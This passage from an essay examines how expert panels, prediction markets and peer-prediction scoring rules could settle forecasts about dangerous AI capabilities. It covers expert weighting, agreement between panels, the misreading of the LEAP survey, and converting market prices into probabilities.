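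"Winning" here means having a higher product of calibration and information. Equal weights had better average calibration on the held-out questions, at 0.54 against 0.43 for performance weights, but gave less informative answers. The choice of weights also affected the accuracy of the middle estimates less than asking experts for ranges did. Simply averaging the experts' middle values produced errors about 1.46 times as large as pooling their full ranges with equal weights, and 1.65 times as large as pooling them with performance weights. Switching from equal to performance weights therefore reduced the error by only about 12%, measured on the same questions used to set the weights.

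In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, Bolger and Rowe (2015) doubt that weighting experts' judgments is worth the effort, arguing that it is very hard to build a reliable and valid measure of expertise on which to base the weights. Cooke (2015), in a reply under the same title, objects that their evaluation did not use the extensive public data on how experts had performed.

Earlier tests by other researchers were less favourable than Cooke's own. Robert Clemen removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested them on the missing question. Performance weights did better in nine of 14 studies, which could easily be luck, and a later analysis of 40 studies by Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found no significant difference. Colson and Cooke reply that this kind of test is biased, because removing a question that an expert answered well lowers that expert's weight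 in the test on that question. They are right about the bias, but most of the favourable evidence comes from Cooke and his co-authors, so more independent tests would be useful.

Another possibility is that the experts with the best scores were just lucky. To check this, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019), in *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, shuffled the answers in each study among its experts 1,000 times. If only luck separated the experts, the real panel's average calibration score would have been higher than that of 95% of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. This happened in 20, so some people do seem to be consistently better than their colleagues at judging how much they know.

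A handful of questions makes it hard to tell exactly which experts deserve the most weight. One study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When the researchers recalculated the weights with three questions left out, seven experts each went from no weight to all of it, depending on which three were missing.

Most experts also do badly, with only 133 of the 516 in the 49 studies having calibration scores above 0.05. If the academy's pool of 27 people for the power-cut question did equally well, about seven would pass, too few to fill nine seats. A better plan is to give everyone in the pool 15 to 20 seed questions before the draw, show them where they were overconfident, and publish the scores of the nine who are chosen. The nine members' credences should still count equally.

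### Would another panel reach the same verdict?

The academy could draw two panels of nine from its pool and give them the same evidence without letting the panels talk to each other. If the panels disagree, the verdict depends partly on which experts were drawn. If 60% of the available experts would vote Yes and the draws are independent, each panel has the 73% chance of a Yes majority calculated earlier, and the two panels reach the same verdict only 61% of the time. If 80% would vote Yes, they agree 96% of the time.

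A single question can't show much about a panel's reliability, so the organiser should give both panels a batch of similar questions. Suppose they judge 40 questions about unused capabilities. Both say Yes to four and No to 30, and they disagree on the other six, with each panel saying Yes to three of those. They agree 85% of the time, but each panel says No to 33 of the 40 questions, so they would often agree even if they ignored the evidence.

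Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Each panel says Yes 17.5% of the time, so the two would agree 0.175² + 0.825² = 71% of the time by chance. Kappa is (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) = 0.48, so the panels achieved about half of the possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa can be low even for careful panels if nearly all the answers are No, so the organiser should publish the full counts beside it.

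A judge may also give different credences on the same evidence at different times. To test this, the organiser could wait a few months after the verdict, give the same judges some of the old files with the names of the developers and models changed, and ask for new credences. If a judge's credence shifts by 20 points, a 20-point gap between two judges may not reflect a real disagreement.

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, offers a rough example of retesting. In the summer of 2025, and again nine months later, the institute asked panellists to rate how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-level scale. Of those who answered both times, 74% stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. Some of the changes were probably reasonable responses to nine months of AI news, whereas a panel that rereads a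 fixed file gets no new evidence.

None of this shows that the verdicts are accurate. When two panels give opposite answers to a Yes-or-No question, one of them must be wrong, so six disagreements in 40 cases mean at least six wrong verdicts out of 80. There could be as many as 74, because both panels could be wrong in all 34 cases where they agree, for example if they relied on the same flawed tests.

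### How AI experts have done on questions that resolved

Experts can mostly agree on a forecast and still be wrong. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, who were asked, among other things, when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments. Most participants expected this after 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*. By April 2025, within months of the survey, measurements made with SecureBio showed that OpenAI's o3 model already did as well.

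Experts and superforecasters made much the same mistake, which affected the study's main result. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached this level. Anyone who quoted the 0.3% was therefore relying on an assumption about AI that was already out of date.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gives a broader record, since 38 of its 172 questions had answers by September 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that the most and least accurate groups among the 169 participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Taking the median of many forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, far more than choosing one group over the other.

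The experts forecast AI progress more accurately than the superforecasters, although both groups underestimated it. The experts had given an average probability of 24.6% to the outcomes that occurred on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, while the superforecasters had given 9.7%. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the olympiad in July 2025, which the experts had thought 8.6% likely and the superforecasters 2.3%.

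By spring 2026, LEAP's superforecasters expected slightly faster progress than its experts. Between 20 April and 11 May, panellists forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the length of software task (in human working time) that the best AI completes 80% of the time. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. For the end of the year, the median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 hours and the median member of the public 3 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos, already close to the experts' year-end forecast. At least 264 experts and superforecasters took part, counting only those who had also completed the first survey.

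Forecasters have also overestimated AI, so assuming that AI is more capable than a panel's members think would not always make the panel's verdict more accurate. In 2025, the non-profit Active Site ran a laboratory trial in which 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Among those with access to AI models, 5.2% finished all three, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports what 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists had predicted. Their median forecast for the group with AI was 27%. The superforecasters were closest at 16%, and the virologists, who knew the most about the work, were furthest away at 40%. The differences between the three groups of forecasters may be partly luck, because the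 groups were small.

Judges on the power-cut panel might underestimate how quickly AI systems are improving at simulated attacks. They might also overestimate how much that improvement helps against a real grid with engineers trying to repair it. The academy should include seed questions on both topics.

### Whether the skill carries over

There are good reasons to expect judges who do well on seed questions to do better on the power-cut question too. Cooke and his colleagues' shuffling test suggests that calibration is partly a lasting trait. A judge whose ranges are always too narrow when estimating success rates in simulations will probably also be too confident about attacks on a real grid. The seed questions can also closely resemble parts of the real question, such as how long engineers take to repair a particular kind of damage.

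Questions that can be resolved differ from those that cannot. Those that resolve within a year or two are often about things that change slowly. In the tournament, individual experts and superforecasters did no better than simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend. A good record on such questions may mainly show that a forecaster expects the world to stay much as it is, which is little help in recognising a new capability.

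Cross-validation doesn't settle this either, because it only tests whether success on some seed questions predicts success on others. Hanea and Nane cite studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on each other. The power-cut question requires both skills, since a judge has to decide whether a system that can get into the network is also likely to be good at keeping the power off.

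The tournament also found almost no correlation between short-term accuracy and beliefs about long-term risk, so nobody can use the accuracy record to decide whether the worried or the sceptical forecasters are right. This doesn't show that forecasting skill fails to carry over to long-term questions. Accurate forecasters may have disagreed about extinction because there is little evidence on it, and some of them may still turn out to be much better judges of it than others. The next group of questions resolves in 2030 and should show whether people who were accurate over three years are also accurate over eight.

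Skill on seed questions probably carries over less the more the real question differs from them. For the power-cut question, bad results on closely related seed questions are a good reason to distrust a judge, but good results are only a modest reason to trust one. For a question about human extinction, even excellent results would be very weak evidence of a judge's reliability.

### When later evidence contradicts the verdict

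An incident can show that a verdict of "not capable" was wrong. For example, the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face would have contradicted any earlier verdict that the AI agents involved could not break into a real company's systems. For the power-cut question, the system would have to date from 2028 or earlier, because a blackout caused by a 2031 model would not show what 2028 systems could do. Even with an older model, investigators would have to check whether it had better tools or more help than the question allows.

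Incidents almost never show that a Yes was wrong, because a capable system may never attack. Judges who worry about their reputations therefore have a reason to lean towards Yes, since only a mistaken No is likely to embarrass them. Scoring panels only on the verdicts that incidents overturn would also be misleading, because the right answer in all those cases is Yes.

A reopening clause would let the organiser change the result when such evidence appears, but this is expensive once an exchange has paid traders. The exchange would have to recover the money from winners who may have spent it, or pay the other side out of its own funds. To avoid this, it would have to hold back payments until the reopening period ends.

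Suppose an exchange holds back all payments for two years after a verdict of No, and there is a 4% chance that new evidence reverses the verdict. At 5% interest, a dollar paid in two years is worth about $0.91 today, so a No contract is worth only 0.96 × $0.91 = $0.87. If the exchange instead holds back just ten cents of each dollar, the wait costs winners about one cent, but traders on the other side can recover only ten cents if the verdict changes.

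The corrected payment may also go to the wrong people. A trader who bought Yes in 2026 for good reasons might sell for $0.04 after the panel says No, perhaps to someone who has heard about an incident that isn't public yet.

For these reasons, payments on the power-cut question should be final. A forecasting platform has more freedom, because it can recalculate scores without taking money from anyone, as long as prizes don't depend on the new scores. The following rule could be added to the panel's clause:

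> 9. The verdict is final for all payments, prizes and official scores. If evidence that appears by 31 December 2033 shows that a verdict of No was wrong, the academy marks it as mistaken and publishes the evidence. It does the same for a verdict of Yes if the evidence behind it turns out to be false. The platform then publishes corrected scores in a separate record.

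## Reading a forecast of what a panel will say

A trader who buys a Yes contract on the power-cut question is betting on what nine judges will announce in September 2029. The contract pays $1 if most of them vote Yes and nothing if most vote No, whether or not an AI system could really have blacked out a city. The price is therefore a forecast of the verdict. It can be very different from the chance that a capable system exists, although journalists and officials will be tempted to treat the two as the same.

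### From a price to a probability

Let p be a trader's credence that a capable system exists. Let s be the chance that the panel says Yes if one does, and f the chance that it says Yes if none does. The panel can reach a Yes correctly or by mistake, so the trader's credence in a Yes verdict is:

q = s p + f (1 − p)

Solving for p gives:

p = (q − f) / (s − f)

Suppose the price is 12%, and traders think the panel would recognise a capable system 80% of the time if one existed and wrongly announce one 10% of the time if none did. Then the implied probability that a capable system exists is (0.12 − 0.1) / (0.8 − 0.1), or about 3%. Nearly ten of the twelve percentage points in the price come from the chance of a mistaken Yes.

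High prices need the opposite correction. With the same s and f, a price of 60% implies that a capable system is 71% likely. Prices below 33% overstate the trader's credence, prices above 33% understate it, and the two match only at 33%.

The formula also gives an upper limit on p that doesn't depend on f. Mistaken Yes verdicts can only raise the price, so p is at most q / s. If traders think the panel would recognise a capable system 80% of the time, a price of 12% means they think the probability that one exists is at most 15%.

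Some platforms could pay out the judges' mean credence instead of a majority verdict, as the power-cut question ideally would. Then s is the mean credence a trader expects if the answer is Yes, and f is the mean credence the trader expects if it is No. If the trader expects the panel to be well calibrated, so that, for example, a capable system exists in 30% of the cases where the judges average 30%, the expected payout equals the trader's own credence and no correction is necessary.

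### When nobody knows how often the panel is wrong

The next table shows what a price of 12% implies about the existence of a capable system under different assumptions about the panel.

| Chance of a mistaken Yes (f) | Panel recognises 60% of capable systems | Panel recognises 80% | Panel recognises 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 19% | 14% | 12% |
| 5% | 13% | 9% | 8% |
| 10% | 4% | 3% | 2% |

When the price is low, the result depends mostly on f, which is hard to estimate. The organiser could give the panel 20 test cases in which the system is known to lack the capability. If the panel wrongly said Yes in two of them, the best estimate of f would be 10%, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 1% to 32%. That range includes every value of f in the table, as well as values that a price of 12% rules out.

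Traders may also disagree about the panel. Suppose a market has two equally wealthy traders, and the price is their average credence in a Yes verdict. One thinks a capable system is 60% likely, but expects the judges to recognise it only 30% of the time and never to say Yes by mistake, and so values the contract at $0.18. The other thinks a capable system is 2% likely, expects a Yes 90% of the time if it exists and 4% of the time if it doesn't, and so values the contract at about $0.06. The price is then about $0.12. Putting this price and the traders' average s and f into the formula gives a 17% probability of a capable system, but their average credence in one is 31%.

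Changes in the price are ambiguous for the same reason. If several experts in the academy's pool publish articles dismissing simulated attacks, the price may fall because traders have learned something about AI, or only something about the judges.

### How 23% of a panel became a 23% chance

The Forecasting Research Institute confused a verdict with a fact in the first report on its panel, LEAP. In November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario. In that scenario, AI can write a Pulitzer-worthy novel, do years of research in months or less, and outperform every freelance software engineer. They reported a 28% chance for a "slow" scenario, in which AI remains a capable assistant.

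The survey asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario at the end of 2030, with "moderate" as the third option. A footnote described the question differently, as the probability that panellists would choose each scenario.

titotal, a blogger on the Effective Altruism Forum, separated three questions that the report had mixed up:

- Will progress be rapid?
- Will "rapid" be the panel's most common answer?
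- What share of the panel will answer "rapid"?

In titotal's example, an expert thinks rapid progress is 23% likely. The expert also thinks "rapid" has a 90% chance of being the panel's most common answer if progress is rapid, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%. If the panel had only a 10% chance of error in each direction, the chance would still be 28%.

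For the question about shares, titotal imagines a panel of 57 people, of whom 49 will choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 if it isn't. The expert has to give a single number, and the best one depends on the scoring rule. If the penalty is the squared error, the best answer is the average, 0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13 = 21.3 people, or 37% of the panel. If the penalty is the absolute error, the best answer is 13 people, or 23%, because any higher number has a 77% chance of being further from the truth. (The post itself gives 20 and 11 people, which don't follow from its head counts.)

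LEAP uses squared error for questions of this type, so this expert should have answered 37%, and the report would have presented that as a 37% chance of rapid progress. Reading the real average of 23% as a probability is just as misleading. If the panel will vote as in the example, a forecast that 23% will choose "rapid" implies that rapid progress has almost no chance of happening. If everyone on the panel will vote correctly, the same forecast implies a 23% chance. If 60% will choose "rapid" when progress is rapid and 5% will when it isn't, it implies a 33% chance.

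### Who found the error, and what the institute changed

In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) first objected that the report had left out the words "best matching". Panellists had to choose one of three scenarios, so someone who expected AI to stagnate would still have to pick "slow". Connacher Murphy, the report's first author, agreed to restore the qualification.

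On 20 November, Bouchard added that the answers did not seem to be probabilities. She compared the question to asking what percentage of volcanologists in 2050 will say that a particular Icelandic volcano has erupted. She argued that because nearly all of them will agree either way, someone who thinks an eruption is 51% likely should answer 100%, and someone who thinks it 49% likely should answer 0%.

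That is correct under absolute error. Under squared error, the best answers would be 51% and 49%, so the institute's reading would have been right if the panel were certain to be unanimous and correct. Her objection still holds, though, because experts are much more likely to disagree about whether AI progress was "rapid" than about whether a volcano erupted.

Some panellists probably misunderstood the question as well. It was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and did not end with a reminder of what to estimate. David Mathers, one of the forecasters, had thought he was supposed to estimate the chance that a scenario would get the most votes. The institute had already excluded a question about AI in schools because respondents interpreted it in opposite ways. Rewording the report can't establish what respondents thought they were answering.

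The institute had corrected the report by 2 December, after discussions with titotal. Its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, now states that the average expert "thinks that 23% of LEAP panelists will say" progress was closest to the rapid scenario. An automatically generated summary in the comments still describes the figure as a 23% chance.

Bouchard also argued that the "slow" scenario was too ambitious, which could have led respondents to expect more progress than they otherwise would. The scenario includes household robots that can load a dishwasher, for example. Murphy replied that some respondents thought AI had already reached the slow scenario. Without a second version of the question to compare, no one can know how much the descriptions affected the answers.

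### Why ask about the panel at all?

The institute's design makes sense because it wants to measure how accurate its experts are, and in 2030 people may still disagree about which scenario came true. A vote gives it an answer to score forecasts against. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, gave the example of Bob, a stubborn expert who will call progress "rapid" whatever happens. Asking Bob what his colleagues will say may be more useful than asking for his own opinion.

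titotal replied that a single answer can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. If he gives a 50% chance that the panel will choose "rapid", he may think rapid progress is 50% likely and trust the panel to recognise it. He may also think its members will answer at random.

Karger also argued that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. titotal accepted that an error in one of 18 questions doesn't invalidate the report, but pointed out that only a handful of the 18 were about AI progress in general. Readers who want to know whether AI is about to transform the world are likely to quote this question.

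titotal suggested asking for three things instead: the probability of each scenario, the probability that each will be the panel's most common answer, and the share of the panel that will choose a scenario if it really happens. That would be much better, because readers could see what experts believe about AI and about the panel. titotal thought the institute could score the last two answers, but it could score the one about shares only if somebody first established which scenario had happened, and the panel exists because nobody can easily do that. It would still be worth asking without a score.

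### An AGI forecast that runs to 2100

In spring 2026, the institute asked LEAP's panellists for the probability that more than half of the panel will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The question was clearer than the 2025 one because it asked for a probability. The median expert answered 80%. If such a majority forms, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

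The Forecasting Research Institute explains this correctly in its summary of the results, but the heading above the explanation gives "a median forecast that it will occur by 2050". A reader who sees only the heading could make two mistakes. One is to overlook the 20% chance that the panel never agrees. Counting that, the chance of a majority by 2050 is 0.8 × 50% = 40%, and it doesn't reach 50% until about 2057. (These figures are approximate, because they combine medians from different questions.)

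The other mistake is to treat the date of the panel's agreement as the date of AGI. Experts might take years to agree that a system qualifies. They might also agree too early, and a question that stays open until 2100 gives them many chances to do so. If the panel voted every year from 2026 to 2099, and each vote had an independent 1% chance of wrongly finding that AGI exists, the chance of at least one false Yes would be 52%. Real votes would not be independent, since many panelists would repeat their earlier judgements, but the risk of a false Yes over the whole period could still be much higher than in any single vote.

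Even so, the 80% figure is fairly robust to the correction. If the panel were certain to recognise AGI and had a 50% chance of wrongly announcing it at some point, the experts' answer would still imply a 60% chance of AGI before 2100. The date is less reliable, partly because it also depends on the definition. The question compares AI with 90th-percentile professionals, but a footnote in the summary compares it with top human performance. Such differences can matter a lot. Bouchard notes that researchers in a 2023 survey gave AI a 50% chance of automating all tasks by 2047, but all occupations only by 2116.

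It is also unclear who would vote in 2050, since Wladawsky-Berger (2025) describes the project as lasting three years. The institute doesn't explain in its summary who would replace the current members. A panellist who was 35 in 2026 would be 108 by the end of 2099. The experts must therefore have been forecasting the opinion of some future panel, and each may have imagined a different one.

Under the rules for the 2030 vote on AI progress, the institute will recruit a new panel if LEAP is no longer available or its membership has changed a lot. The panel will be 40% computer scientists, 10% economists, 15% people from industry and 35% policy specialists. This mix was supposed to match LEAP's membership, but the experts in the first three surveys were 22% computer scientists and 20% economists. The difference may not matter much, because the professions gave similar forecasts. But a panel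 recruited decades from now could have the right mix of professions and still apply a different standard for AGI. The definition of AGI helps to prevent this by comparing AI with professionals' performance in 2025.

### When forecasts influence the verdict

The formula treats s and f as fixed, but the forecasts may change how the panel votes. On a panel as large as LEAP, publishing the forecasts is a bigger concern than strategic voting. In 2030, unsure panellists might avoid "rapid" because they remember that their colleagues expected few people to choose it. The institute plans to reward honest votes with a score that compares panellists' answers, but it hasn't settled on a method.

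On a small panel, the main danger is that judges will treat the market price as evidence. Traders may know things the judges don't, but the price also reflects how traders expect the judges to decide. If the price is low because traders expect the judges to be cautious, a judge who becomes more cautious after seeing it counts the panel's caution twice.

In the worst case, the market price determines the verdict it is supposed to predict. Suppose the evidence is evenly balanced and the judges decide to follow the market, voting Yes if the price is above 50% and No if it is below. Traders will appear to have predicted the verdict correctly either way, even though the price contained no information about AI.

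Paying out the judges' mean credence would weaken this effect but not remove it. Suppose the judges give the price a weight of 30% and their own reading of the evidence 70%. If both are at 20%, the contract pays $0.20. A trader who pushes the price up to 50% raises the payout to $0.29. If they already held 100,000 Yes contracts, they would gain $9,000 on them, minus whatever they lost by buying more at inflated prices.

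Traders could also lobby the judges. If a trader holds 200,000 Yes contracts, raising the chance of a Yes by two percentage points is worth $4,000. If the judges seem likely to vote No by five to four, changing one judge's mind could be worth up to $200,000. The trader might pay for a study, place an article in a newspaper or invite a judge to lunch. The exchange can reduce this incentive by limiting how many contracts anyone may hold. With a limit of 5,000, no trader could gain more than $5,000 from changing the verdict.

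Some lobbying would help the panel. A trader who found an overlooked test report would have a strong reason to send it to the judges, and the panel would be better informed for reading it. The rules should therefore let traders submit evidence, as long as everyone can see what they send. Keeping the judges' names secret until the verdict would make lobbying harder, but it would also prevent the public from noticing conflicts of interest. The following rule could be added to the panel's clause:

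> 10. Judges may not use prices or forecasts of their own verdict as evidence, and the briefings may not mention them. Anyone may send evidence or arguments to the academy by 31 July 2029 if they disclose any bets they hold on the question. The academy passes everything it receives to all nine judges and publishes it with the verdict, except for confidential documents, which it lists. Judges must report any private contact about the question, and the academy publishes those reports too.

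Ignoring the price may waste some information, since traders sometimes notice things that experts miss. But judges can't tell from a price why traders bought or sold, whereas they can check a document or question its author. The rule still lets judges consider forecasts of other events, such as whether a system will pass a simulated attack.

### How to report the forecast

Anyone publishing a forecast of a panel's verdict should follow these rules:

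1. Name the panel in the same sentence as the number, including in headlines. "A 12% chance that the panel will say Yes" is accurate, but "a 12% chance that AI can black out a city" is not.
2. State whether the number is a probability or a share of the panel. If it is a share, name the scoring rule and whether respondents knew it.
3. Quote the question's exact wording and definitions. If a summary has to shorten them, link to the full text.
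4. If a date assumes that the event will happen, give the chance that it won't as well, or calculate the overall chance by that date.
5. Explain who will vote and what happens if the panel no longer exists.
6. Ask forecasters for their own credence in the fact, and for the chance of a Yes verdict if the fact is true and if it is false. Publish these answers separately from the scored forecast, because nobody can check them in the same way.
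7. Don't convert the forecast into a probability of the fact without stating the assumed s and f. If they are uncertain, give a range.

For the power-cut question, a newspaper could write: "Traders see a 12% chance that a panel of nine experts will decide next year that an AI system could have blacked out a large city by the end of 2028. The chance that such a system exists could be between nearly zero and 19%, depending on how often the panel makes mistakes." The newspaper should explain further down the article that the upper figure assumes the panel would recognise at least 60% of capable systems and would wrongly say Yes in at least 1% of cases where no such system exists.

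## Scoring forecasters when no verdict will ever come

Forecasters who answer the power-cut question in 2026 must wait until September 2029 for a verdict, and a question about human extinction may never get one. Economists and computer scientists have designed ways to pay for such forecasts by comparing each person's report with other people's rather than with the outcome. Under the right assumptions, participants do best by reporting honestly. Lehmann (2025) reviewed more than 25 of these methods in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*. He doesn't yet recommend using them in science, policy or business, because the experimental evidence is sparse and weak.

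### Using one expert's report to predict another's

The simplest method rewards two people if their answers match. In 2004, Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish used it in a computer game in which two players labelled the same image. The game produced useful labels cheaply, but it gave players no reason to share unusual knowledge. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species.

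Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, reduces this pressure to give the common answer. Suppose everyone starts out 10% confident that a system capable of causing the power cut exists. Each expert then studies some evidence alone and finds it either alarming or reassuring. The chance of finding it alarming is 80% if such a system exists and 20% if not.

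By Bayes' rule, an alarmed expert's credence rises to 31%, and they should expect a colleague to be alarmed with probability 38%. A reassured expert's credence falls to 3%, and they should expect a colleague to be alarmed with probability 22%. The organiser asks only whether the evidence was alarming, and turns the answer into a forecast of what a randomly chosen colleague will report. The expert then receives a Brier penalty:

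penalty = (f − y)²

Here f is 0.38 for a report of "alarming" and 0.22 for "reassuring", and y is 1 if the colleague reports "alarming" and 0 otherwise. If the colleague is honest, an alarmed expert expects a penalty of 0.237 for telling the truth and 0.265 for lying. For a reassured expert, the figures are 0.169 and 0.198. Honesty is best even for alarmed experts, who expect to be in the minority. If the organiser instead paid for matching answers, alarmed experts would do better to report "reassuring".

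This guarantee requires everyone to start from the same credence and react to evidence in the same way, and the organiser to know all the numbers. Suppose one expert starts at 50% and finds the evidence reassuring. They expect a colleague to be alarmed with probability 32%, which is closer to the 38% implied by an "alarming" report than to the 22% implied by a "reassuring" one, so they expect to score better by falsely reporting "alarming".

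Honesty also isn't the only stable outcome. If everyone agrees to report "reassuring" whatever they find, each person's penalty falls to 0.047, compared with an average of 0.187 when everyone is honest, and the organiser pays more for uninformative reports.

In a 2014 study, Alice Gao and colleagues recruited online workers to play a simple version of peer prediction over many rounds. The players quickly settled on dishonest answers that paid better, while a control group on fixed pay was more honest. Lehmann points out that the experiment made collusion unusually easy because players could learn from repeated rounds. Honest answers also took no effort, which favoured fixed pay. But the result shows that a badly chosen reward can make people less honest than fixed pay does.

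### The Bayesian truth serum

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a method that doesn't require the organiser to know the shared starting credence. Each expert answers two questions: was your evidence alarming, and what share of the other experts will say theirs was? The score rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted:

score = ln(xₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σ xⱼ ln(yⱼ / xⱼ)

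In the first term, k is the expert's own answer, xₖ is the share of experts who gave it, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The second term rewards accurate predictions, where yⱼ is the share the expert predicts for each answer j. This term is zero if all the expert's predictions are exactly right. The organiser chooses its positive weight, α.

Suppose a large group answers under the same assumptions as before. Alarmed experts predict that 38% of the group will report "alarming", and reassured experts predict 22%. The table shows the score each answer would get from the first term.

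| | If a capable system exists | If none exists |
|---|---|---|
| Share reporting "alarming" | 80% | 20% |
| Geometric mean of predictions of that share | 34% | 24% |
| Score for "alarming" | +0.85 | −0.19 |
| Score for "reassuring" | −1.17 | +0.07 |

An alarmed expert, who thinks a capable system is 31% likely, expects to score 0.13 by reporting "alarming" and −0.31 by reporting "reassuring". A reassured expert expects to score −0.16 by reporting "alarming" and 0.04 by reporting "reassuring". Honest reports have the higher expected score because experts who find the evidence alarming have reason to think that alarm is more common than the others will predict.

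The experts must still share a starting credence, interpret evidence the same way and expect one another to be honest. The original method also needs a large group and a fixed list of answers, so it wouldn't suit nine judges reporting credences. However, later versions work with two or three people.

Because the formula is hard to explain, most experiments have instead tested the effect of just telling participants that honest answers will earn the most. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method". Ray Weaver and Prelec tried it in 2013 on a question about donating to charity. People who answered hypothetically said they would give 77% of their earnings, while people who actually had to pay gave 44%. When the researchers told a group answering hypothetically that honest answers would earn the most, the figure fell to 47%.

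This shows that people respond to the promise, but it doesn't test the formula, and the promise may be false if other people lie. One of Weaver and Prelec's experiments came closer to testing the formula. Participants received no promise but saw their scores after each answer, and over time they claimed to recognise fewer made-up names.

A 2019 study of long-term energy prices shows how the method can go wrong with real forecasts. Experts who predicted that Australian oil prices would rise by 11% to 25% received a high score, as did those who predicted a rise of at least 51%, but those who predicted a rise between these ranges received a negative score. A sensible measure of accuracy would not rank the middle answer below the answers on either side, so the experts probably didn't meet the method's assumptions.

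### Reciprocal scoring

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed a method that is much easier to explain. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong records, divides them into two separate teams and asks each person to predict the other team's median. Prizes are larger for smaller squared errors:

error = (p − m)²

Here p is the person's forecast and m is the other team's median. If the other team's median on the power-cut question is 20%, a forecast of 26% has an error of 0.0036.

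The method can also estimate causal effects. For a mask mandate, the organiser asks how many people will die without one, then how many will die if the government imposes one immediately. The difference is the estimated effect. Because the question specifies an immediate mandate, it avoids the problem with conditional markets described earlier. An organiser could similarly ask how likely the hospital attack would have been to succeed with AI and without it.

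Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* explains the incentive with the idea of a Schelling point, an answer people choose because they expect others to choose it. If forecasters expect each other to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

But other answers can be stable too. In an example from Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without any work, 100 million after a quick search or 500 million after careful modelling. Once they agree, nobody gains by changing their answer. Karger and colleagues then assume that Anna always works hard, that the others know someone will, and that everyone expects careful work to lead to the same answer. Under these assumptions, 500 million is the only stable answer.

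The assumption that careful work leads to one answer is doubtful for AI risk. In the adversarial collaboration described earlier, the sceptics finished with a median of 0.12% and the concerned group with 20%. If these were the two teams and each expected the other to answer honestly, the sceptics would report 20% and the concerned group 0.12%. Assigning people to teams at random avoids this absurd result, but everyone should then report the median they expect from the whole pool, which depends on whom the organiser recruited.

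Private information is another problem, because to score well, forecasters should ignore anything the other team won't discover. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding a document, there is only a 0.5% chance that they all miss it. But if each has only a 0.1% chance of seeing it, as with a confidential test report, the chance that they all miss it rises to 95%.

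The designers tested the method in a randomized experiment with 1,284 people recruited online, who each completed ten forecasting tasks. One group earned money for accuracy under a proper scoring rule, another earned money for predicting the forecasts of superforecasters, and a control group had no accuracy incentive. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the control group. Those predicting superforecasters' forecasts also spent as much time and consulted as many sources as those paid for accuracy.

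These results are encouraging, but the experiment did not test the hardest part of the method, in which two equally skilled teams have no real outcome to aim for. Participants instead predicted the answers of superforecasters, a separate, more skilled group whose members were themselves scored against real outcomes. Lehmann notes that participants may have treated those answers as close to the truth. Teams in the harder setting might behave differently.

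In the other study, two teams of superforecasters predicted each other's estimates of how 13 US government policies would affect COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021. Their medians were fairly similar, and both teams thought that some policies would have much larger effects than others. The designers argue that the resulting ranking looks sensible in hindsight. But nobody can observe how many people would have died under different policies, so the study mainly shows that the method is practical and that the two teams agreed.

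Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, suggest using reciprocal scoring for forecasts of risks to humanity. They accept that the gains in information may be modest and may only help with planning one to five years ahead, but argue that even these gains would be very valuable if they prevented a catastrophe.

### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan and colleagues designed a market whose participants can learn from each other's forecasts. For the power-cut question, it would work like this:

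1. The organiser opens the market at a starting probability, such as 10%.
2. A participant sees all the earlier reports and submits a new probability. Each person takes part once.
3. A computer ends the market with a fixed probability α. If the market continues, the next participant arrives.
4. When the market ends, the last report becomes the reference probability, r.
5. The last k participants receive a flat fee. Everyone before them receives a payment for improving on the previous report.

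payment = r ln(q / q₀) + (1 − r) ln((1 − q) / (1 − q₀))

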